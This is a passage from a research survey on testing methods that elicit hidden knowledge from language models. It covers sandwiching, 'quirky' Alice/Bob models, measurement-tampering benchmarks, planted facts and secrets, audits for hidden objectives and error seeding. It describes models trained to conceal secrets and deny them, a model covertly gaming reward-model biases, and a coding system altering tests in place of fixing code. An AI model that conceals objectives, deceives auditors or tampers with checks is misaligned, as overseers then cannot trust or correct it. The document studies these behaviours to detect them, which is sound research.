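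The objection applies to some questions of concern more than others. "Is the factory making drones?" is as short and objective as any forecasting question, but it has no answer key because somebody may be hiding the answer. Breaking a long question into short ones could help with research plans and code, but not if the plan's designer has made each part look harmless.

People often reply that the set of scorable questions keeps growing. Until recently, the main mathematical tests for AI were competition problems with known answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the release as a move to open research questions, where checking is harder and slower. If formal proof, simulation and laboratory automation improve, researchers could test latent knowledge methods on harder questions each year.

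This growth is more useful if researchers save their probes' answers. Someone who recorded a probe's answers to 1,000 unsolved questions today could score some of them in a year and more in five, without having seen the correct answers when choosing the method. The scores would show how the probe does on questions that nobody could check when it answered them. But they would cover only questions that somebody later found a way to check, so they would include no deception good enough to defeat every check.

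## Testbeds in which only the experimenters hold the true answers

Saving a probe's answers until somebody can check them may take years, and some questions never become checkable. Researchers can avoid the wait with a testbed. They take questions whose answers they know, withhold the answers from the elicitation method, and train it on the kind of flawed or partial evidence people would have if nobody knew. Then they score the method against the withheld answers. Three designs differ in what the method receives:

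| Testbed | What the method may use | What the experimenters hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Judgments of people who lack the relevant expertise | Experts' verdicts |
| Quirky language models | Correct labels on easy questions that the model answers truthfully | Correct labels on hard questions that the model answers falsely |
| Measurement tampering | Sensor readings, some of them faked | What really happened |

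In a strict testbed, researchers also choose the layer, prompt and training length without looking at the withheld answers, because they wouldn't have those answers in real use.

Evidence can also be correct but incomplete. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that span several specialities, where an expert may know only that one option is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might rule out the heart condition without knowing the right diagnosis. Suppose each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy *A* then picks the ruled-out option (1 − *A*)/3 of the time, so a model that does this on 10% of questions has an accuracy of 70%. The researchers tested their accuracy estimates on popular benchmarks with known answers. In real use, the calculation would overestimate accuracy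 if experts mostly ruled out options so implausible that no model would choose them.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019. Sandwiching places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as the more capable group would want, without that group's help. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable health advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or a medical text.

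*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts then grade the result, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the technique and try again. The goal is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without experts to correct them. Sandwiching therefore tests both how accurate a method is and whether people can tell when it has become reliable.

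Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from the academic benchmark MMLU. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories under a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. The table shows their accuracy on 100 questions per condition, next to the model's best result without human help.

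| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions but was right on only 81% of them. The vote multiplies the four people's probabilities as if their errors were independent, so it overstates confidence when the same assistant has misled several of them.

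The experiment was also easier than real use, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties, recognizing a reliable method without feedback. They also left out one participant from each group of five, because those two people did better alone than the model.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the same design. Its non-experts are users who want software but can't fully specify it or check the result, and the researchers measure how close these users' supervision comes to an expert's.

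Cotra argues that if the same tools succeed in sandwiching experiments across several domains and for people of several skill levels, they should keep working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, since she sees no particular reason for them to stop there. The human simulator gives one possible reason. A technique could get non-experts to agree with experts by making the model report what experts would conclude, and it would then stop working where experts are wrong. A sandwiching experiment can't reveal this because it uses the experts' verdicts as the answer key.

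A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the problem is new enough for practice to help much. The commenter compared the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. People have dealt with that situation for centuries, yet the commenter would still expect an owner who knows the law to get a much better contract.

### Alice, Bob and 96 quirky models

Sandwiching requires people and takes time. Mallen and colleagues built a testbed that needs no participants, by fine-tuning models to be wrong on cue. Every prompt mentions either Alice or Bob. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. The errors follow simple rules, such as:

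- **Addition:** Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he calls "22 + 59 = 91" true.
- **Capitals:** Bob thinks the most populous city in a region is its capital.
- **Hemispheres:** Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.
- **Authors:** Bob accepts an author who has the right first name.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of these 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The base models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to them.

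The main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that named Alice. It then tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts that named Bob, where the model no longer answered truthfully.

In Alice's prompts, a probe can fit the labels by tracking either the correct answer or the model's output. Bob's prompts distinguish between the two. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the correct answer, while in later layers they sometimes switched to the model's output. The correct answers were still recoverable in Bob's prompts, where a probe trained with true labels had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 in Alice's prompts.

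Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts likewise did not simply match the model's output in Alice's prompts. The models seem to represent both sets of answers whether the prompt names Alice or Bob, so the training labels determine which set a probe finds. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model represents the answers of every character it can imitate, because activations can hold only a limited amount of information.

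### Performance gap recovered

Mallen and colleagues summarize each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the true answers, of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the gap was 0.34. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 75% of it:

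0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34 ≈ 0.79

So even a perfect PGR would mean an AUROC of 0.87. When the researchers did not restrict the training and test questions by difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

The unsupervised methods did worse, especially when they trained on every example. The AUROCs here follow from the average floor and ceiling.

| Method | Training examples | Gap recovered | AUROC |
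|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% | 0.58 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% | 0.65 |

Including the hard questions in the unsupervised method's training removed most of the benefit, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose which end of the probe's scale meant "true". This is unexpected, because an unsupervised method should gain from training directly on questions that nobody can label. The names Alice and Bob may have been a salient distraction, like "Banana" and "Shed" in the film-review experiment.

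However, the unsupervised probes' AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted their AUROC on Bob's hard ones well, and these probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output. Supervised probes were better on average but less predictable. If unsupervised probes were as predictable elsewhere, people could use their scores on checkable questions to estimate their scores on uncheckable ones. But the evidence comes from a single family of testbeds.

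Averages also hide large differences between datasets. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and on the sentiment of product reviews, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On the capitals dataset, the floor (0.89) and ceiling (0.93) are so close that the PGR is almost meaningless: a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would have a PGR of −100%. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs over datasets before calculating the ratio.

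The results also depended on the setup. With Mistral 7B, using a mixture of prompt wordings instead of one lowered the average PGR over all methods from 63% to 41%. The best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%, while the unsupervised methods fell to about zero. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA reduced the best method's average from 76% to 69%.

The withheld answers also influenced the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training distribution, measured from 0.5, was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer reached 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. Applying this rule requires labels only for checkable questions, but the researchers adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers do better in Bob's prompts. The scores may therefore somewhat overestimate what a person without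 the withheld answers could achieve.

### Flagging answers without correcting them

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answer was untrustworthy, without working out the right one. For each question, they collected the scores that probes gave at every layer. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the scores from Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question lay from its centre:

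Distance = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of scores for the new question, *μ* is the average list, and Σ shows how the scores vary together. A large distance suggests that the model is processing the question unusually. With the best probes, this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was not trained on any of Bob's prompts.

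Part of that success came from a flaw in the testbed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by noticing when the name was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They trained the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with 12 other names of each kind.

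Detection got worse or did not improve on every dataset except modular addition. One detector that could also use unlabelled test prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On the datasets without arithmetic, all detectors for the Llama model averaged below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked well for every model and task.

The withheld answers could not have exposed this flaw, because a detector that only looked for "Alice" gave the right verdicts. The researchers had to suspect the shortcut and rebuild the data to remove it. Benchmarks can also change as other people reuse them. *MechELK* (2026) reports results on the quirky models but describes the data as 1,200 factual questions. That doesn't match the original 12 datasets, so its results are hard to compare with those of Mallen and colleagues.

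### Sensors that can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a testbed much closer to the SmartVault. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate success when the desired outcome has not happened. For example, a coding system might alter a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

Each example in their datasets has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the method never sees. The examples are split into a trusted set and an untrusted set. Tampering does not occur in the trusted set, so the measurements there always match the truth. The untrusted set includes examples where every measurement is positive. These are real positives if the outcome happened and fake positives if it did not.

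One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and the program then prints three measurements: the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and a text description that should mention a diamond. In one fake positive, the protector's code fixes the shine reading and the description so that they always indicate a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond and leaves the rock, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

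Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements from the code. To do this well, the model probably has to track what happens to the diamond. They then tried to turn this predictor into a classifier of the truth, and scored it by the probability that it ranks a real positive above a fake one. A classifier that perfectly predicted the measurements would score 0.5, because the measurements are identical in both cases.

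Several of their techniques train a new probe on the predictor's activations:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering:** If the measurements contradict one another, somebody may have tried to tamper and failed. The probe learns to recognize these cases, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- **Dirtiness probing:** The probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
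- **Probing after concept erasure:** The researchers remove the direction that encodes "all measurements are positive" from the activations. They then train a probe on the trusted set using what remains.

The results differed a great deal between the four datasets:

| Dataset | Hidden truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
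| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story makes its profit target or deceives the auditor | All three probes above beat the baselines |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Two of the probes beat the baselines but fell short of a probe trained on true labels |
| Function correctness | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | Nothing clearly beat the baselines |

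The paper gives inconsistent results for the diamond dataset. According to the main text, no technique came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but a summary table lists four that did. In the story dataset, "truth" means GPT-4's answer to a question about the story, so the experimenters' answer key is a model's judgment.

The simplest approach trains probes only on the trusted set. On the stories, these probes scored well below 0.5, which means they ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. They had learned a feature that matched the truth in every trusted example but was negatively correlated with it elsewhere.

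Roger and colleagues suspect that tampering is easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge, because failed attempts leave traces. If someone hacks one of two cameras, the footage won't match. Their text and programming datasets lack this structure. A program with an ordinary bug, for instance, may pass some tests and fail others without any tampering. They also note that training a system for good measurements would encourage it to leave no traces, so failed attempts might become too rare to learn from. They suggest that people could deliberately produce examples of partial tampering.

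Johnston and colleagues run anomaly experiments with a similar structure, but with a faulty rule of thumb in place of the tampered measurements. They try to detect when a model uses the faulty rule, whereas Roger and colleagues try to recover the true outcome.

### What the testbeds leave out

The base models behind the quirky models had already learned most of the relevant facts about cities and sums from ordinary text. Fine-tuning taught them when to answer falsely, and it also trained them to answer correctly, including on hard questions, when the prompt contained Alice's name. This may have made the truth easier to find than in a model trained on flawed feedback throughout. The lower scores after full fine-tuning are some evidence for this, though the drop was small.

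Roger and colleagues did not train their predictors on the true outcomes, so any knowledge of the diamond had to come from learning to predict the measurements. This makes their setup closer to Christiano and colleagues' vault than testbeds that train the knowledge into the model directly. For example, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) train models to use a secret and deny knowing it.

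The experimenters also had to choose errors they could describe. Each of Bob's rules fits on one line, and the vault programs draw on 76 hand-written templates for the harder actions. Roger and colleagues warn that techniques may exploit patterns introduced by the templates. The datasets also leave out the kinds of tampering that nobody can think of, which are the ones that make a question uncheckable. Adding more datasets like these would not fill this gap. Five of the 12 quirky datasets are arithmetic with the same mistake in the first digit, so they count for fewer than five independent tests.

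The testbeds also differ in which wrong reporters they can expose. Bob and Alice disagree about some of Alice's easy questions, so the training labels already rule out a probe that uses Bob's rule. In the vault programs, the measurements match the truth on every trusted example, so a reporter that repeats them fits the training data perfectly, as a human simulator would. This may be one reason why the results there were less consistent. Quirky models could test the same thing if researchers trained probes only on easy questions where Alice and Bob agree. Even then, a reporter of what well-informed people believe would pass, because people know the answers in all of these testbeds.

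The models were also honest on the trusted examples, and real models may not be. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always relies on something other than the truth, but whose answers are false only on questions people can't supervise. A probe trained on its easy answers could learn whatever the model relies on, and changing the name in the prompt would not reveal this. They suggest that future testbeds use more natural supervision, such as training on human preferences, with no sign in the prompt of which labels are unreliable. The method would then have to catch outputs that reproduce labelling errors.

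None of these experiments gave the models an incentive to defeat the method. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, and they propose testing the techniques on agents trained by reinforcement learning to avoid actions that a detector would flag.

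## Planted facts and secrets

In the testbeds above, including the quirky models, most of the knowledge came from ordinary text, and researchers had to infer which facts a model had learned. They can also train a piece of information, called a planted fact, into a model to test whether an elicitation method can recover it. Because they chose the fact, they have a label for what the model knows, provided the training worked.

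A planted falsehood also distinguishes a method that reads the model's beliefs from one that has only memorized facts. If researchers convince a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, the first method should return 450°F and the second 350°F. Scoring the methods against truth labels would wrongly favor the second.

### Transcripts and synthetic documents

One way to plant a fact is to fine-tune a model on example conversations in which the assistant acts on that fact. For one of their models, Cywiński and colleagues used 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health, with answers that assume the user is a woman. No example mentions the user's gender, so the model has to infer it to predict the answers. Further examples teach the model to deny knowing the user's gender.

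The other way, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses text that resembles what the model first learned from, all written as though the fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted facts in Llama 3.3 70B like this:

1. Describe in several paragraphs a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have a language model write varied documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then criticize and revise them.
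3. Fine-tune the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages help to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers.

Documents of this kind do little to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. If every textbook recommends 450°F, the model learns that cakes bake at 450°F and also that people think so, and both reporters answer 450°F. To separate them, the documents would have to describe something that the people in them get wrong. A secret can separate the two reporters more easily. If a conversation gives no hint of the user's gender, a reporter that predicts what a reader would conclude can only guess.

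### Guessing a model's secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models, each with a different kind of secret:

| Secret | What the model does | Where the secret comes from | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints but never says the word | Inferred from 300 training conversations | The word, in one guess |
| An encoded instruction | Obeys it but won't reveal it | Each prompt | The instruction, in five guesses |
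| The user's gender | Answers accordingly but denies knowing it | Inferred from 500 training examples | Male or female, in one guess |

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave each model a task that required its secret. For instance, they asked the first family for hints about a word of its choice, to see whether it chose the secret one. All three families did about as well as the original model did when its prompt stated the secret.

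The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. In the baseline condition, it received only a question and the audited model's reply. In the other conditions, it also received the output of an elicitation method. Some of these methods used only the audited model's inputs and outputs. Others read its activations, for example by listing the words that the activations in a middle layer most resembled.

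On ordinary questions, readings from the activations raised the auditor's success in most cases. The same readings from the original model, which had no secret, did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which that model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from the planted secret and not just from the question.

When questions asked for the secret directly, the best methods had the model continue text that someone else had started. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instructions and on the user's gender, where guessing would be right half the time. Readings from activations also beat the baseline, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, which leaves little trace of the secret in the activations. A probe applied to a refusal could therefore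 miss knowledge that the model would use in another conversation. No method worked well for the secret word.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective instead of a fact in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and teams then searched for it. The model had learned to seek high scores from the reward models that rate a chatbot's answers during training. It tailored its answers to their biases and refused to reveal this. The teams' task was harder because they did not know what kind of secret to expect. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, helped uncover the objective.

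Cooney considers the evidence that the model learned this objective among the strongest in the literature, because the model also catered to biases held out of its training. Marks and colleagues also suggested that a model trained for secrecy may keep its secret mainly when it writes the assistant's replies. Cywiński and colleagues applied this idea by having their models write the user's side of the conversation.

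### How deeply a planted belief goes

A model might repeat a planted fact without believing it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact like genuine knowledge. They compared planting facts through synthetic documents with using a persuasive system prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

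The edits performed poorly throughout. Both the prompt and the documents led models to use a planted fact in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. When a second model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted models often abandoned it, but the models trained on documents usually defended it. Telling the document-trained models that their training had included something false and asking them to reason from first principles lowered their belief only slightly. Longer reasoning, tested up to 1,200 tokens, also made little difference.

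Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false, so no single label describes what it believes about gravity.

Slocum and colleagues then applied ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge. These rated most of the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. These probes could detect most of the planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones:

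| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Technical claim | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
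| Claim against basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A probe can detect a planted falsehood without detecting that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference. They also planted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing planted material, but this may not have removed every such cue.

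### Confirming that the planting worked

Researchers who plant a fact in a model still have to check that the model believes it, because training can fail, or can teach the model what to say without changing what it believes. This check is itself a test of belief, and planting was meant to provide labels for validating such tests without relying on one.

The problem is clearest when researchers use the method they are testing to check that the planting worked. Suppose they plant 100 facts and the model comes to believe all of them, but a probe detects only 60. If they use that probe to confirm the planting, they discard the other 40 as failed plantings, and the probe then scores 100% on the remaining 60. Slocum and colleagues used truth probes as evidence that models believed their planted facts, so those results can't also be evidence that truth probes work.

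Using a different check is better but still circular. As Cooney points out, researchers can then build only models whose hidden beliefs show up in at least one setting. Those beliefs may also be easier to detect in other ways, so a method could do well on all of these models and still miss a belief that doesn't show up in any setting.

A check may also be too lenient. The gender model passed Cywiński and colleagues' test. Cooney later gave it new tasks in which the user's gender mattered only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on it. The version meant to treat the user as female treated the user as male 23% of the time.

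Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, had the same difficulty while trying to build one model that believes any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the fact it was about. They measured how often the model acted on a new fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

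Such behaviour could come from belief or from a learned habit of following the marked text. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate further, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this made the measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model to do well on it. They then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" showed up in the activations. The signal was high when the original model processed a false fact in its prompt and low in the trained models. This shows that the method can detect disbelief in a model that hasn't been trained to act convinced, but it may miss disbelief in a model that has.

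Researchers can avoid the circularity if they only want to catch harmful behaviour. When they plant a hidden goal for an auditing exercise, they need to show that the model pursues the goal, which they can observe, but not that it believes it has one. This works for goals but not for questions such as whether the factory in Tanzania is making drones, where people want to know what the model believes.

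### Error seeding

Even if a planted fact has taken hold, recovering it doesn't by itself show that a method would recover knowledge nobody planted. Software testers have made a similar inference from planted errors. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested adding known errors to a program and recording how many a tester found. He took the idea from an air-defence system that showed its radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used such errors to estimate how many faults a program still contained.

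Suppose a researcher plants 20 faults in a program. A tester finds 15 of them, along with 6 natural faults that nobody planted. She has found 75% of the planted faults. If natural faults are equally easy to find, the 6 are also 75% of the total:

Natural faults = 6 × 20/15 = 8

So about two natural faults remain undetected. With only 20 planted faults, the estimate is rough. The 95% range for the tester's success rate is about 53% to 89%, which would put the total number of natural faults between 7 and 11.

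The assumption that planted and natural faults are equally hard to find matters more. If planted faults are twice as easy to find, the tester has found only 37.5% of the natural faults, so there are 16 and 10 remain. Her results would look the same either way. Weinberg conceded that planted errors resemble real ones less closely than artificial aircraft resemble real aircraft.

The same calculation could apply to a model. If an auditor plants 20 secrets, and an elicitation method recovers 15 of them and also reports 6 unplanted things that the model seems to know and conceal, the estimated total of unplanted secrets is 8. But a tester can usually confirm a natural software fault by running the program, whereas a report that a model secretly knows something may be a false alarm. If two of the six reports are false, the estimate drops to about 5. On questions that people can't check, nobody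 could tell which reports to remove.

A more modest use of seeding is to treat 75% as the method's chance of recovering any concealed fact. This doesn't require counting the natural secrets, but it still assumes that planted and natural secrets are equally easy to recover.

### Traces that fine-tuning leaves

There is direct evidence that planting can make secrets easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they started from. They ran each pair on random web text and averaged the differences between the two models' activations over the first few tokens. The text was unrelated to the planted material, but the differences often pointed to that material. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences corresponded to words such as "culinary".

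An AI agent that received these differences and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Because every training example has the same theme, a model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no trace.

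These traces had already distorted one test of elicitation methods. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word and gender models without unrelated data, and reading the activations worked unrealistically well on the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-related data. In the final version, no method did well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

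Minder and colleagues found that their agents no longer succeeded when synthetic documents were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the proportion Slocum and colleagues used. But in one of the three small models they tested, even a little web text weakened the planted belief along with the traces. Researchers therefore have to choose between a fact that may be too easy to find and one that the model may not believe.

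The way researchers plant a behaviour also changes how easy it is to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made models harder to audit. An auditor's success rate on seeded secrets would therefore depend on how they were planted, and so would the resulting estimate of how many natural secrets remained, even if the natural secrets were the same.

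*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring such artefacts before using a model in a test. One measure is how accurately a classifier can tell the model's written reasoning from the original model's, where 50% accuracy means it can't. Another is whether differences between the two models' activations reveal the planted behaviour. Both measures rely on the assumption that a realistic model would look much like the original. That assumption is hard to check because researchers lack confirmed examples of highly capable models that hide objectives nobody gave them.

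Planting could also make a fact harder to read. The analysis by Slocum and colleagues suggests that models may represent planted facts somewhat like hypothetical scenarios, so a probe trained on ordinary truths could miss a planted fact that the model acts on. Sutradhar and Roger found that planting a single fact with synthetic documents damaged a model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, and a truth probe may rely on similar distinctions. Researchers who use the seeding formula therefore can't be sure whether its estimate is too high or too low.

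### Concealed knowledge that no researcher planted

A better comparison would be a model that conceals something without researchers arranging it. Chinese models that censor themselves come close. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 test questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. To get correct answers, they had an uncensored model answer each question 20 times and kept the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500.

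Across ten answers to each question, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models stated 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it stated 73%. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have already been stored in the model. The simplest method for detecting false answers was among the best. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Its verdicts were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model.

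Some methods performed differently on the censored models than on the planted secrets. Having the model continue a reply that somebody else had begun helped in both cases. Having it write the user's next message had been one of the best methods on the planted secrets, but it made the censored models less accurate than asking them directly. Sparse autoencoders had helped the auditor find planted secrets, but Casademunt and colleagues found no good evidence that they helped with the censored models. The planting may not explain the whole change, because stating many historical facts is a different task from revealing one hidden word. Even so, the 90% success rate on planted secrets would have been a very poor predictor of how the user-message method did on censored ones.

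*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests the same probes on natural and planted secrets. The natural cases are false statements by models developed in China, and the planted ones come from eight models that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of the eight steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. Using the same probes on both gives a more direct check of whether planted and natural secrets are equally easy to find.

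Natural secrets have the same circularity, because the evidence that a model knows a fact is still that it sometimes answers correctly. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew both true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. A fact that a model concealed every time would look the same as one it had never learned. The censored facts are also public, so people could write the answer key without relying on the model.

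## Evaluating tests without a gold standard in medicine and psychometrics

Doctors often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without an answer key, since they can't be certain which patients are ill. Statisticians have studied this problem for more than fifty years, and some of their methods estimate a test's accuracy from unlabelled cases. The methods use four terms:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of ill people for whom the test is positive.
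- **Specificity:** the share of healthy people for whom the test is negative.
- **Prevalence:** the share of the tested people who are ill.
- **Gold standard:** a reference test with a sensitivity and specificity of 100%.

A probe's sensitivity is the share of true statements it marks as true, and its specificity is the share of false statements it marks as false. Prevalence is the share of all statements that are true.

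Gold standards are often missing or hard to use. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives several examples. Pathologists can diagnose cancer from tissue, but doctors take tissue only when they already suspect cancer. Expert microscopy is the usual standard for malaria, though nobody knows how accurate a given microscopist is. Latent tuberculosis infection has no gold standard at all.

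### Treating an imperfect reference as perfect

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. The usual reference test finds 80 of them and wrongly marks 18 of the 900 healthy people as ill. A new test makes no mistakes, but the researcher evaluating it treats the reference results as correct. The new test is positive for only 80 of the 98 people the reference marks as ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 82%. Its specificity appears to be 98% (882 of 902), although all its apparent errors are errors of the reference.

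Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, point out that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are if researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. Labelling errors penalize the direct translator in the same way. Errors in the reference can also make a test look better than it is. If the reference misses 20% of the patients, a new test that copies it will appear perfect while missing the same patients.

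One way to correct for an imperfect reference test is discrepancy analysis, in which researchers use a third test to settle the cases where the new test and the reference disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates. Cases in which both tests make the same mistake never reach the third test. Researchers who rechecked only the labels that a probe disagreed with would likewise miss the errors that the probe and the labels share. In modified versions, researchers also recheck some of the cases where the tests agree, but according to the review, it is still unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

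### Counting equations and unknowns

Latent class analysis estimates the prevalence of a disease and the accuracy of every test without a trusted reference. It treats the disease as a hidden yes-or-no variable and infers these quantities from the pattern of test results. A first check on whether this is possible is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent result frequencies.

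Two tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination add up to 100%, so the data contain only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Many sets of values therefore fit the data equally well.

*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* shows this limit in 93 samples from infected foot wounds. With only a genetic test and a bacterial culture, the estimates depended on the starting values of the calculation. Adding a third test, a microscope stain, produced a solution in which culture had a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 100%.

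Hui and Walter give general formulas for *R* tests and *S* populations. The data contain (2^*R* − 1)*S* independent numbers, and there are 2*R* + *S* unknowns if each test's accuracy is the same in every population.

| Tests | Populations | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
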